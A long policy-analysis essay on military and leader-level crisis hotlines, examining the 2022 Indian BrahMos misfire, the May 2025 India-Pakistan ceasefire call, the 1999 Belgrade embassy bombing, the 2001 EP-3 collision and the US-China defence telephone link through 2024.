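India had no clear duty to call Pakistan. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile. The accident agreement had reached the end of its term, and it covers only accidents involving nuclear weapons. US Air Force intelligence lists the BrahMos as a conventional missile, so an Indian officer who invoked the agreement would have implied that this one was linked to the nuclear arsenal. But the DGMOs already talked every week and did not need a treaty to do so. The gap in the agreements helps explain why no duty officer had standing instructions to call, but not why the government waited two days.

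One innocent explanation is that the news travelled slowly inside India. The defence minister told parliament that "it was later learnt" that the missile had landed in Pakistan, according to Rediff (2022). USIP takes this as a hint that India did not track it. The air force had fired the missile, but the hotline ended at army headquarters, so the report also had to pass from one service to another. Ruhee Neog, an Indian security analyst, suggests in APLN's *An Accidental Missile Launch and a Lesson for Indian Communications* that the government may have wanted to establish the facts before committing itself publicly. She also quotes a retired air vice marshal who thinks the head of the air force would have known of the launch within five minutes.

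Slow reporting could explain why India didn't call in the first few hours, but not on the second day, because Pakistan had by then announced at a press conference where the missile came down. India could also have called without knowing the location, since it only needed to say that a missile without a warhead had been fired by mistake and that no others would follow.

Embarrassment fits the second day better. A government lawyer told the Delhi High Court in 2023 that "we stood embarrassed before the international community", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023). But he was defending the dismissals a year after the misfire, so his remark is weak evidence of what ministers felt that night. A hotline call would also have been private unless Pakistan chose to publicise it. Some Indian officials may have hoped that Pakistan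 would never identify the object, since the first report in *Dawn* described the crash of a private aircraft, but there is no direct evidence of this.

India had also agreed in January 2022 to sell BrahMos missile batteries to the Philippines for about $375 million. Industry officials told The Wire that the authorities knew how badly any hint of a malfunction could affect the sale. India's first statement still admitted a malfunction, and officials began to blame human error only after the inquiry had started. Fear for exports may explain that change, but it doesn't explain the two days of silence before the first statement very well.

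Military secrecy is another possible reason. MyInd's *BrahMos missile misfiring into Pakistan cost India ₹24 crores* (2023) reports that the government later told the court the evidence was too sensitive for a court martial. If the missile had a wartime route in its guidance system, Pakistan would have learned something about Indian targeting from a full explanation, though much less from a short call.

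Neog compares the 2022 accident with September 2016, when Indian soldiers raided militant camps across the Line of Control, the military boundary in Kashmir. India's DGMO told his Pakistani counterpart within a day. India had planned the raid, so officials could work out beforehand what to say and who would say it. In 2022 nobody had prepared a message for an accident. Confusion and the lack of a procedure probably delayed the call at first, and reluctance to admit the mistake probably prolonged the silence. That reluctance is an inference from how India behaved, since no official has explained the decision.

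A prompt call would almost certainly have come too late to affect the flight, which lasted less than seven minutes. It could have helped in the hours that followed, when Pakistan had bases on alert and, if Bloomberg's sources are right, was readying a missile. Pakistan could have checked India's claim about the warhead against the wreckage. *Accidental/Inadvertent Indian Missile Launch and Procedural Arms Control in South Asia* uses the accident to test several remedies, including alerts before training and a duty to notify the other side of incidents.

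### The ceasefire call of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of orchestrating the attack, which Pakistan denied. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, and the two countries attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery for the next four days. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from both countries and concluded that most of the escalation was deliberate.

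The hotline did little to slow the escalation. India's DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said afterwards that his side had tried to contact his Pakistani counterpart soon after the first strikes to explain them, but that the Pakistanis had refused to talk. On 9 May Pakistan's military spokesman was still rejecting calls for de-escalation, saying of the Indians, "they should take a hit". That night Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles at India, and early the next morning India struck Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the authority that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not meant to threaten the nuclear forces, but she considers the Nur Khan strike the most serious risk of inadvertent escalation in the crisis.

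Later that morning Ghai received a hotline message asking whether he would speak to his counterpart. The two generals talked at 15:35 Indian time and agreed to stop firing at 17:00, by Ghai's account in NDTV's *'Received A Message From Pak'*. The ceasefire covered land, air and sea, and they arranged to speak again on 12 May, according to BasisPoint Insight's *India Agrees To Ceasefire, Military Asserts Pakistan Air Defence Rendered Untenable* (2025). Each side accused the other of breaking it that night. On 11 May Ghai used the hotline to complain and warn that India would respond if it happened again, according to The Fiji Times' *Indian military warns Pakistan against ceasefire violations* (2025). The truce held, and the generals spoke again the next day.

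The DGMOs were well placed to do this because each could pass orders to the forces that had to stop firing, and their offices had arranged a ceasefire along the Line of Control in 2021. A dedicated line also helped because much of the other information was false. McClafferty describes deepfake videos and audio clips in which Indian officials apologised and Pakistani leaders admitted defeat.

The two sides disagree about why Pakistan asked to talk. Open's *IAF pounding of air bases, command and military infra forced Pak* (2025) gives the Indian version, that damage to Pakistan's air bases forced it to seek contact. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire and later claimed credit for it, linking it to a prospective trade deal. Christopher Clary, a political scientist, examines the sequence of events in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called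 the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after intelligence that officials described to CNN as alarming, he phoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a dramatic escalation.

Vance made that call at about 21:30 Indian time on 9 May, before the heaviest night of strikes, so his warning did not prevent them. Pakistan's request came after those strikes, which fits India's account. But Clary also concludes that the United States played a major part in the final hours, and McClafferty's interviewees could not say exactly what way out it had offered. American pressure and Indian air strikes may both have influenced Pakistan. India has long refused outside mediation over Kashmir, and a call between two generals let it accept a ceasefire without conceding that anyone had mediated.

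By the afternoon of 10 May 2025, both governments were ready to stop fighting, whoever deserves the credit for that, and the generals only had to agree on a time. Each government could also present the ceasefire at home as a success. A call about the missile on 9 March 2022 would have brought India no such benefit. India would have had to admit a blunder to an enemy without knowing whether Pakistan would believe the explanation or keep it private.

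A similar call would be harder to believe now. In 2022 India had never attacked Pakistan with a cruise missile, so Pakistani officers could reasonably assume that a lone BrahMos was a test missile gone astray. In May 2025 India deliberately used the BrahMos against Pakistan. McClafferty warns that if an accident like the one in 2022 had happened during that fighting, it could have looked like an attack and prompted immediate retaliation.

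## The embassy bombing of 1999 and the aircraft collision of 2001

By mid-1998 the United States and China had a telephone line between their presidents and an agreement that their navies and air forces would hold regular talks. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton for six days. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft. China held the American crew for eleven days, and none of the main accounts mentions a call between the presidents during that time.

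### What the two countries had by 1998

Clinton announced the presidential line at a summit with Jiang in October 1997 as a way "to confer at a moment's notice", according to a transcript kept by the USC U.S.-China Institute. The foreign ministers signed the agreement for it during a visit to Beijing that ended on 1 May 1998, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Clinton first used the line on 25 May, to talk with Jiang for 40 minutes about India's nuclear tests, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* (1998).

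The hotline between the American and Chinese leaders was a voice line, which American and Soviet negotiators had rejected in favour of text in 1963. Either side can prevent a phone call by declining to arrange it, because both leaders have to be on the line at once, whereas a teleprinter prints a message even if the other leader doesn't want it.

The two defence ministries had signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, on 19 January. It provided for annual meetings of two or three days led by an admiral or general, for working groups, and for special meetings if both sides wanted them. It did not set up an emergency line or require either side to report an accident. Unlike the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, it had no rules on how close ships and aircraft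 could come to each other. The annual meetings did not take place every year, and the one in April 2002 was only the third, according to the Office of International Information Programs (2002), part of the State Department.

### Belgrade, May 1999

Early on 8 May 1999, Beijing time, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about twenty embassy staff. American officials said that evening that the planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office and had the wrong location for it. The table shows what happened next, in local dates, and is mostly based on *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* (2008), by the Chinese political scientist Wu Xinbo.

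| Date | American messages | In Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | The ambassador, James Sasser, apologises to the foreign ministry. Clinton calls the bombing a "tragic mistake". | Leaders meet in the morning and let protests go ahead. |
| 9 May | Clinton sends Jiang a written apology and tries to telephone him. | Leaders suspend military contacts and human rights talks. Officials decline to arrange the call. |
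| 10 May | Clinton apologises publicly at the White House. | The foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, demands an official apology, an investigation and punishment of those responsible. |
| 11 May | | Chinese media report the American apologies. |
| 13 May | Clinton signs a condolence book with the Chinese ambassador present. | Jiang gives a speech honouring the dead. |
| 14 May | Clinton and Jiang speak by telephone. | |

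Wu's source for the refused call is an American account, a chapter by Kurt Campbell, who was a Pentagon official at the time, and Richard Weitz in a 2006 book from the Carnegie Endowment. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's record, *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), notes only that the presidents spoke on the night of 14 May at Clinton's request.

Jiang was in a weak position at home. He had staked much on friendship with Washington, and his premier, Zhu Rongji, had just returned from the United States without the agreement he wanted on joining the World Trade Organization. The China specialist Paul Godwin writes in Scobell and Wortzel's *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking Under Stress* (2005) that critics were now calling Zhu a traitor and Jiang soft on the Americans. The leaders also believed the attack was deliberate. According to Wu, they assumed that "rogue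 elements" in the American military and intelligence services had planned it.

Clinton's letter and an earlier one from the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, did not make a friendly conversation any easier. Both defended the air campaign, and Albright's accused China of siding with the Yugoslav president. Wu thinks Chinese media probably held back the apologies until 11 May because the government considered them inadequate. On the day Clinton signed the condolence book, the Chinese ambassador told the White House that Jiang was ready to talk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis ‘Crucial Test’*.

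People still cite the episode as a reason for doubting new channels. In September 2026, Lim and Kok (2026) wrote in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the bombing. That is too broad, because Sasser reached the foreign ministry within hours, although the Americans could not reach Jiang.

### The collision off Hainan, April 2001

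The maritime agreement gave both militaries a chance to discuss the danger before the collision. At a meeting held under the agreement in Honolulu in May 2000, Chinese officers complained that American reconnaissance flights were coming too close to China's coast and could cause trouble. The senior American officer, Lieutenant General Michael Hagee, remembers replying that the United States had "no intention of modifying what we are doing". A Chinese official later said that the flights had increased from about 200 a year to four or five a week, a modest rise to roughly 210 to 260 a year. Chinese fighters began flying closer to the American aircraft, and Washington protested in December and again in January.

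Admiral Dennis Blair, then head of US Pacific Command, had the defence attaché in Beijing deliver another warning a few weeks before the collision. In *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), The Wire China's oral history of the crisis, Blair says he never found out whether the warning reached anyone beyond the officers who received it.

At 9:07 a.m. on 1 April 2001, about 100 kilometres off the Chinese island of Hainan, the Chinese fighter pilot Wang Wei made his third close pass at a US Navy EP-3. His jet hit one of its propellers and broke apart, and he died. The EP-3, with 24 people aboard, fell thousands of feet before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control. He landed at Lingshui, a Chinese naval airfield on Hainan, 26 minutes after the collision. Godwin writes that Osborn had sent 10 to 15 distress calls and heard no reply, possibly because the tower was not listening on that frequency. Osborn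 says that the second Chinese pilot asked his superiors for permission to shoot down the EP-3 and that they refused.

The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, began telephoning the foreign ministry that morning, but nobody would take his calls. The ministry apparently had no round-the-clock operations centre, Darryl Johnson of the State Department recalls in *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), from ADST's archive of interviews with American diplomats. Most of the senior leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. The ministry received Prueher that evening, at seven by Johnson's account and about nine by Prueher's own. An assistant foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, told him that the crew was safe and that the United States was to blame. China announced the collision publicly about 13 hours after it happened, according to the Congressional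 Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001).

By then Pacific Command had put out a statement asking China to return the crew and aircraft and to speed up any repairs. Wu reports that Beijing found the statement arrogant, given that a Chinese pilot was missing. On 2 April President George W. Bush said publicly that he was "troubled by the lack of a timely Chinese response" to requests to see the crew. Jiang responded publicly the next day, demanding an apology and an end to the flights. American diplomats first saw the crew at around midnight on 3 April, more than 60 hours after the landing.

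Zhou and Prueher then bargained over the wording of an American letter. The foreign minister's memoir, *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang, 2009), records eleven rounds of talks and six drafts between 5 and 10 April. The first draft expressed only "concern" about the pilot, and the second offered regret but ruled out an apology. The Americans said that Bush had approved the third draft and that they would make no more changes, but they later made more. The words "very sorry" first appeared in the fifth draft, on 8 April.

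In the final letter, *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*, Prueher asked Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". He also used "very sorry" about the EP-3 entering Chinese airspace and landing without verbal clearance, but did not accept blame for the collision. Tang had experts translate the phrase into Chinese words that can mean a deep apology. Beijing could then claim an apology that Washington could deny making. The crew flew out on 12 April.

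Some useful messages bypassed the official talks. Prueher had earlier made friends with two people close to Jiang, one of them the president of the Bank of China, and he sent messages through them when he suspected the foreign ministry was not passing on his views correctly. On a visit to Chile, Jiang remarked that people who bump into each other in the street normally say excuse me. Dennis Wilder, who ran China analysis at the CIA, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) that his office told Bush this meant Jiang would settle for less than a formal apology.

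When the two governments met on 18 April to discuss the collision and the return of the aircraft, China refused to hold the talks under the maritime agreement. It put its foreign ministry in charge instead of its military.

### Why Chinese leaders did not answer

Several of the Americans involved concluded that Chinese officials could not speak until their leaders had agreed on a position. Prueher thought the hierarchy wanted "a pretty good game plan" before talking to anybody. Some years later, Blair attended a seminar in Beijing where Chinese participants confirmed that they had not worked out what to do. On leaders taking calls in a crisis, Wilder says Chinese contacts have told him, "Our system does not allow for that kind of free play." Wu agrees that Beijing had no clear approach until the third day.

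This explanation accounts for much of the delay in 2001, but as Wu points out, officials did not need an agreed position to tell the embassy that the crew was unhurt. It fits 1999 less well, because the leaders met and made their first decisions within hours of the bombing, yet officials still refused Clinton's call the next day. One piece of evidence for it also looks doubtful. Johnson remembers the 2001 talks virtually stopping when Jiang left for Latin America on 4 April and reviving when he returned, around 9 April. But Jiang was not due back until 17 April, and according to Tang, most of the drafting was done while Jiang was away and Hu Jintao, then vice-president, was in charge.

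Poor reporting from the armed forces probably slowed agreement. Blair learned at the seminar that the navy, the army, the provincial governor and others in Hainan had sent Beijing five reports of the collision, all different. Ted Gong, an American consular officer sent to the island, recalls local officials telling him they had no telephone line to Beijing. The ministry had promised access to the crew on the second day, but the Americans had to wait another day, which persuaded Johnson that the ministry's promises did not necessarily bind the military.

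There is less evidence that the armed forces lied. Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, watched Prueher, a former naval pilot, explain to Tang why a slow propeller aircraft could not have rammed a jet flying 300 metres away. Some of the Chinese diplomats looked shocked, and Moriarty was convinced they had just realised the military had deceived them. Wu also doubts the military's information, because the Chinese side stopped pressing the question of blame once negotiations began. However, Prueher says he and the secretary of state, Colin Powell, had themselves decided to drop the question. The second Chinese pilot may also have made an honest mistake, because the EP-3 swung sharply left after the impact and he could have mistaken the swerve for the cause of the collision.

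The generals do not seem to have been running policy either. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2001 the foreign ministry and Jiang set out China's position first. The defence ministry said nothing until 4 April, and its statement left out the demand for an apology. Faulty military reporting can hardly have been the problem in 1999, since Washington had admitted dropping the bombs.

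Godwin thinks Jiang drew out both crises on purpose. The Americans wanted a quick settlement, so by keeping them waiting he could make them plead for one and show his critics that he was tough. The events of 1999 support this fairly well. Jiang agreed to talk only after Clinton had apologised in public and signed the condolence book. When an American envoy brought the official explanation of the bombing to Beijing in June, Jiang had left the city, presumably to avoid him.

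The evidence for 2001 is mixed. Tang writes that he met Prueher on 4 April to increase the pressure on the Americans, but he applied that pressure by talking to them, and China's leverage by then came from holding the crew. His memoir also presents the outcome as a Chinese victory, which gave him a reason to make the strategy look more deliberate than it was. A Chinese diplomat told Wu that the leaders decided early that the collision was an accident and that they should settle it as soon as possible. According to Wilder, Chinese censors took down online calls to attack American missions.

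Most likely, Jiang was unwilling to talk in May 1999, and his government was disorganised on 1 April 2001 and bargaining from the next day onwards. All three would have looked much the same from Washington. In 2001, China's actions reassured American officials. Blair saw none of the military preparations that would have accompanied a planned attack, and Wilder reasoned that a president who feared a serious crisis would not leave for a tour of Latin America.

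### Whether faster contact would have changed the outcome

An earlier call would probably have done little to change Chinese minds about the Belgrade bombing. Jiang already had Clinton's written apology. He had no good reason to believe that the bombing was an accident, and Clinton could hardly have given him one by telephone, since China rejected even the detailed explanation that the envoy brought in June. Wu argues that the Chinese might have reacted very differently if Clinton had promptly apologised and promised an investigation, punishment and compensation. But that argument is mostly about what Clinton said, and he could have made the apology and promises on television.

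In an early call, Clinton might have persuaded Jiang to send more police to the US embassy in Beijing sooner. On the night of 8 May, protesters outside threw rocks and a few petrol bombs, and before dawn the staff were destroying documents in case the crowd broke in. The protests subsided on 11 May as news of Clinton's apology spread, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Rejects Milosevic Claims, Doubles Air Attacks*, although the police had begun to restrict them the day before.

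Faster contact would have helped more in 2001. If the foreign ministry had told Prueher on the first afternoon that the crew was safe and that his diplomats could visit the next day, Bush would have had much less reason to complain in public. Wu believes that Bush's statement hardened the Chinese position and forced Jiang to respond himself. The Pentagon had also ordered three destroyers to move closer to Hainan, but the White House reversed the order on 3 April.

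It is less clear that the presidents themselves should have talked. Cole (2001), a short news item titled *China*, relays a report that Bush thought he had freed the crew by not telephoning Jiang, who could then give way without seeming to obey him. But Wilder remembers the White House being frustrated that Jiang would not come to the phone, so Bush may have presented the lack of a call as a good decision only afterwards. In any case, the two governments needed another week of almost daily meetings to agree on the letter, so a quicker start might have brought the crew home two or three days earlier.

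The silence would have been far more dangerous if the EP-3 had crashed. Osborn thinks that if he and his crew had died, Americans might have concluded that China had shot them down. The surviving Chinese pilot would have been the only witness, and Washington would have waited half a day for his account and had little reason to believe it.

At the seminar Blair attended, Chinese participants proudly presented a new system for managing crises. Wilder considers the problem unsolved, because President Joe Biden asked many times to speak to Xi Jinping during the Chinese balloon incident of February 2023 but never got through.

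## The US–China military telephone link since 2008

After the crises of 1999 and 2001, American defence officials wanted their own line to the Chinese military, so that they would not have to rely on a presidential call or on the foreign ministry answering the phone. President George W. Bush raised the idea with Hu Jintao in September 2007, and the two sides reached an agreement in Shanghai in February 2008 (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). In April 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made the first call on the Defense Telephone Link, an encrypted line between the two defence ministries. He congratulated his counterpart on a promotion (Baker 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*).

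### How a call works

For the two ministers to speak, one side has to request a call and the other has to accept it. In 2015 the two militaries added video and agreed on a written procedure. Under it, the side that wants to talk sends a proposal giving the caller, the person it wants to reach, the reason, and a preferred and an alternative time.

| Step | Routine call | Crisis call |
|---|---|---|
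| Advance notice | 48 hours | None required |
| Written reply, yes or no | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Call takes place | Preferably within 48 hours of the request | Preferably within 48 hours of the request |
| If the person requested is unavailable | Either side may suggest someone else | The same, to avoid delay |

The crisis procedure requires no advance notice, but it doesn't shorten the time allowed for a reply. By comparison, Johnson and Kosygin finished their exchange of 10 June 1967 in a little over three hours. The procedure is also voluntary, and a government that sends a written refusal within a day has complied with it.

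David Sedney, the Pentagon official who negotiated the link, says in *'It just rang'* (Knickmeyer, 2023) that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. On more sensitive subjects, he says, they said they would call back once their leaders were ready to talk, but did not.

In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, recalls that the Americans called and "it just rang". About 24 hours passed before the two militaries spoke. Pacific Forum (2022) found no sign that anyone used the link when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in December 2016.

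Another problem is that China's defence minister, who handles relations with foreign militaries, doesn't command the forces. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, does. In 2021 the new American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the commission, instead of the minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing reportedly rebuffed him three times (AFP, *Bad connections*, 2021). Austin eventually spoke to Wei in April 2022, more than a year after taking office. Unlike the Indian and Pakistani generals of May 2025, Wei could only pass a message on.

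### The 2014 memorandums

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi announced two military agreements in November 2014. Neither is legally binding.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) began with two annexes. One covers briefings on defence white papers, strategies and similar announcements. The other covers invitations to watch exercises, which the host should send at least eight weeks ahead. Despite the memorandum's title, neither annex requires notice of a missile launch or of an exercise to which the host has invited no observers. The 2015 call procedure became the third annex.

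Officers were to meet each year, just before the larger Defense Policy Coordination Talks, to review the past year's notifications and telephone calls. The Americans could ask there why a call had gone unanswered, but only in years when China agreed to hold the larger talks.

The second agreement, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), covers encounters between ships and aircraft. It supplied the rules of conduct that the 1998 maritime agreement lacked. The two ministries added an annex on air-to-air encounters in September 2015, according to the text recorded by the USC U.S.-China Institute. Pilots should keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", as The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents* reported. The annex does not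 define a safe distance in metres, so Chinese and American pilots can disagree about whether a pass broke the rules.

### General Milley's calls, October 2020 and January 2021

The link's best-known success came on 30 October 2020, four days before the American presidential election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior American officer, called General Li Zuocheng, head of the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department. American intelligence suggested that the Chinese feared an attack. Relations were bad, American forces were exercising in the South China Sea, and Chinese officials worried that President Donald Trump might start a crisis to help himself win. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) credits unofficial contacts with alerting the Pentagon to those worries.

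The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa revealed the call in their 2021 book *Peril*. By their account, Milley told Li that the American government was stable and would not attack. He added, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." They also described a second call, on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. Milley told Li that the United States was "100 percent steady" and that democracy could sometimes be sloppy.

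Trump called this treason, and several Republican senators said Milley should leave his post. They accused him of promising an adversary, without the president's knowledge, that he would warn it of a US attack. If he had, he would have broken the rule that civilians control the military.

Milley testified to Congress in September 2021 that the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had directed the October call and that eight people had sat in on it. He said he was certain that Trump did not intend to attack, and that it was his job to convey this. On the promise, he said he had told Li that a war would come only after a period of rising tension and many calls, and that he would probably be one of the callers. He denied that he would ever tip off an enemy about a surprise attack.

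Milley testified that the Chinese had asked for the January call on 31 December, so the riot cannot have prompted the request, although it gave the two men something urgent to discuss. Eleven people attended the call. Christopher Miller, then the acting defence secretary, later said that he had not authorised it. Milley said that he had coordinated it with Miller's staff, and both statements may be true.

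Nobody has shown that China was about to do anything dangerous in October 2020, so it would be an overstatement to say that Milley prevented a war. He was reassuring a worried government, and most of what he said was cheap talk in Fearon's sense. His remark about rising tension was probably more useful than his promise to call, because the Chinese could check it by watching American bases and carriers.

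The calls show that senior Chinese officers will use a line to the Pentagon when they want information. In October they feared an attack, and in December they requested the call themselves. That call still took eight days to arrange, far longer than the 48 hours the 2015 procedure recommends.

### The talks China cancelled in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. China claims the island as its territory and had warned against the visit for months. Xi had raised Taiwan with President Joe Biden by telephone on 28 July. After Pelosi arrived, China held large exercises around the island and fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding waters, some of them over Taiwan. Austin and Milley tried and failed to reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Freeman and McFarland.

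On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks: those between theatre commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, illegal migration, transnational crime and legal assistance in criminal cases, but did not list the telephone link among these measures.

In the Chinese account, Washington caused the crisis and then complained about its consequences. The foreign ministry said Pelosi had gone to Taiwan in disregard of China's "strong opposition and serious representations". Chinese officials rejected the American argument that the president could not control Congress, saying that Pelosi was the third-ranking figure in the American government and had travelled on a US military aircraft. The defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, said the United States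 had created the tension on its own initiative, and that communication required sincerity. On this view, if China had continued the talks, Washington would have concluded that it could act as it liked on Taiwan and still enjoy normal military relations.

American officials said that China had overreacted and cut contact when both sides needed it most, as missiles were landing near Taiwan. They acknowledged that some channels between senior officers remained open. Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, later accused China of opening and closing channels to show whether it was pleased.

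Both accounts treat the cancellations as a deliberate message, but they differ over whether China should have sent it that way. Better communication beforehand would probably not have helped much, since Xi's position was clear and the White House knew it. American officials told Freeman and McFarland that it had been like watching "two trains on a collision path", with each government convinced that it was within its rights.

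Smaller encounters continued after the cancellations, but naval and air officers had lost the maritime meetings where they regularly reviewed dangerous incidents. Cancelling the policy talks also removed the annual review of telephone calls.

### The balloon, February 2023

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. Within hours, Austin asked to speak to Wei, who declined. Wei's ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Washington said the balloon was for spying, while China maintained that it was a civilian weather craft blown off course and that shooting it down was an overreaction.

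According to Freeman and McFarland, the Americans had understood that the link was set up for exactly this kind of event. But Austin was calling after the aircraft had fired, so the call could prevent little. He could have explained that the United States planned no further action, but China could see that for itself over the following days.

A call from Beijing to Washington would have been more useful. The balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January. The Pentagon disclosed it on 2 February, before China had offered any explanation, and Beijing expressed regret the next day. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, called off a trip to Beijing that was meant to improve relations. If the Chinese account is true, somebody in China could have known for days that a balloon was drifting towards the United States by accident, and an early warning would have made that account far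 more believable. If Washington was right, China had an obvious reason not to call.

Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, also avoided a formal meeting with Austin at a conference in Singapore that June, though the two men shook hands at dinner. China objected to the sanctions that Washington had imposed on Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons.

### Risky intercepts and the "seatbelts" argument

While the talks were suspended, the Pentagon began publishing figures on Chinese intercepts of American aircraft. In October 2023 it reported more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts in the region since the autumn of 2021. That is about one every four days, and more than in the entire previous decade. The total was nearly 300 when intercepts of allied aircraft were included.

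An intercept, in which one country's military aircraft approaches another's to identify or escort it, is routine and usually safe. The Pentagon used "coercive and risky" to describe conduct such as reckless manoeuvres, very close or fast approaches, pointing lasers, and releasing flares or chaff (strips that confuse radar) near another aircraft. On 24 October 2023, a week after the Pentagon released the figures, a Chinese fighter flew within 10 feet of an American B-52 bomber at night.

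The figures have weaknesses, since one of the parties compiled them, "coercive" is a judgement about motive, and the Pentagon released pictures and video of only some cases. China disputes the Pentagon's account and released its own footage of what it called harassment by an American destroyer. Still, the growth is too large to dismiss as a change in labelling.

Beijing objects that the Americans want to make their surveillance flights near China's coast safer, when the problem is the flights themselves. Chinese surveillance aircraft do not routinely fly close to California. If the two militaries agree on safe distances and a reliable telephone line, the flights become less dangerous for the Americans, who can then make more of them. Freeman and McFarland call this the "seatbelts for speeders" argument. Beijing also fears that a code of conduct would legitimise the flights by treating them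 as something to manage rather than stop. In Singapore, Li Shangfu asked why all these incidents happened near China and not near other countries. His remedy was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away.

The United States replies that the law allows any country to conduct military surveillance beyond another's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. China says that hostile surveillance is not allowed in the waters further out, where it has economic rights. Washington also says that it will keep flying with or without safety rules, and that refusing them therefore only makes a fatal accident more likely. Kurt Campbell, who handled Asia policy under Biden, complained in 2025 that China had resisted even "basic rules of the road", The Watch reports.

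The argument depends partly on whether danger reduces the number of flights, and the record suggests that it has little or no effect. The Americans kept flying after the Chinese complaints of 2000, resumed the flights after the collision of 2001, and continued them despite more than 180 risky intercepts in two years. A Beijing research group led by Hu Bo, a scholar at Peking University, has counted about 1,000 American reconnaissance sorties a year over the South China Sea alone. If danger has so little effect, making the flights safer is unlikely to increase their number much.

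The point about legitimacy is harder for the Americans to answer, because a rule on how close a Chinese fighter may come to an American surveillance aircraft assumes that the American aircraft will be there. China signed such rules in 2014 and 2015 anyway, and the intercepts got worse, so Chinese commanders may have seen the risk as a way to pressure Washington.

The seatbelts argument also does not explain every unanswered call. It fits the surveillance flights well, but not the balloon, which was Chinese and over the United States. Slow decision-making in Beijing, as in 2001, better explains that refusal, as does Ratner's complaint that Beijing withholds contact to show displeasure. Freeman and McFarland add that some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call would waste.

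Hu Bo argues instead that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in power, while China is the weaker side and cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University similarly argues that Beijing prioritizes building up and concealing its ability to retaliate over reassurance. Both arguments imply that China might become more willing to talk as its forces grow.

### The restoration of November 2023 and the missile test of 2024

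Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed to restore the military exchanges China had cancelled: contact between senior leaders, policy talks, maritime meetings and calls between theatre commanders. Xi had already removed Li Shangfu, which ended the dispute over sanctions. The chiefs of the two militaries spoke in December. Austin and China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, held their first conversation in April 2024, one of many contacts at the time, according to Robertson (2024), in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*. In September Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US Indo-Pacific commander, spoke by video with the head of China's Southern Theater Command, whose forces operate in the South China Sea.

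American officials said that risky intercepts became much less frequent after the summit. This decline does not show that the telephone link helped, because the same improvement in relations that restored the talks could have led Xi to restrain his pilots without any conversation with the Pentagon.

On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental ballistic missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. An unannounced launch might have alarmed American warning officers. The Pentagon confirmed it had received some advance notice and called this a step in the right direction. Japan said it had received no notice.

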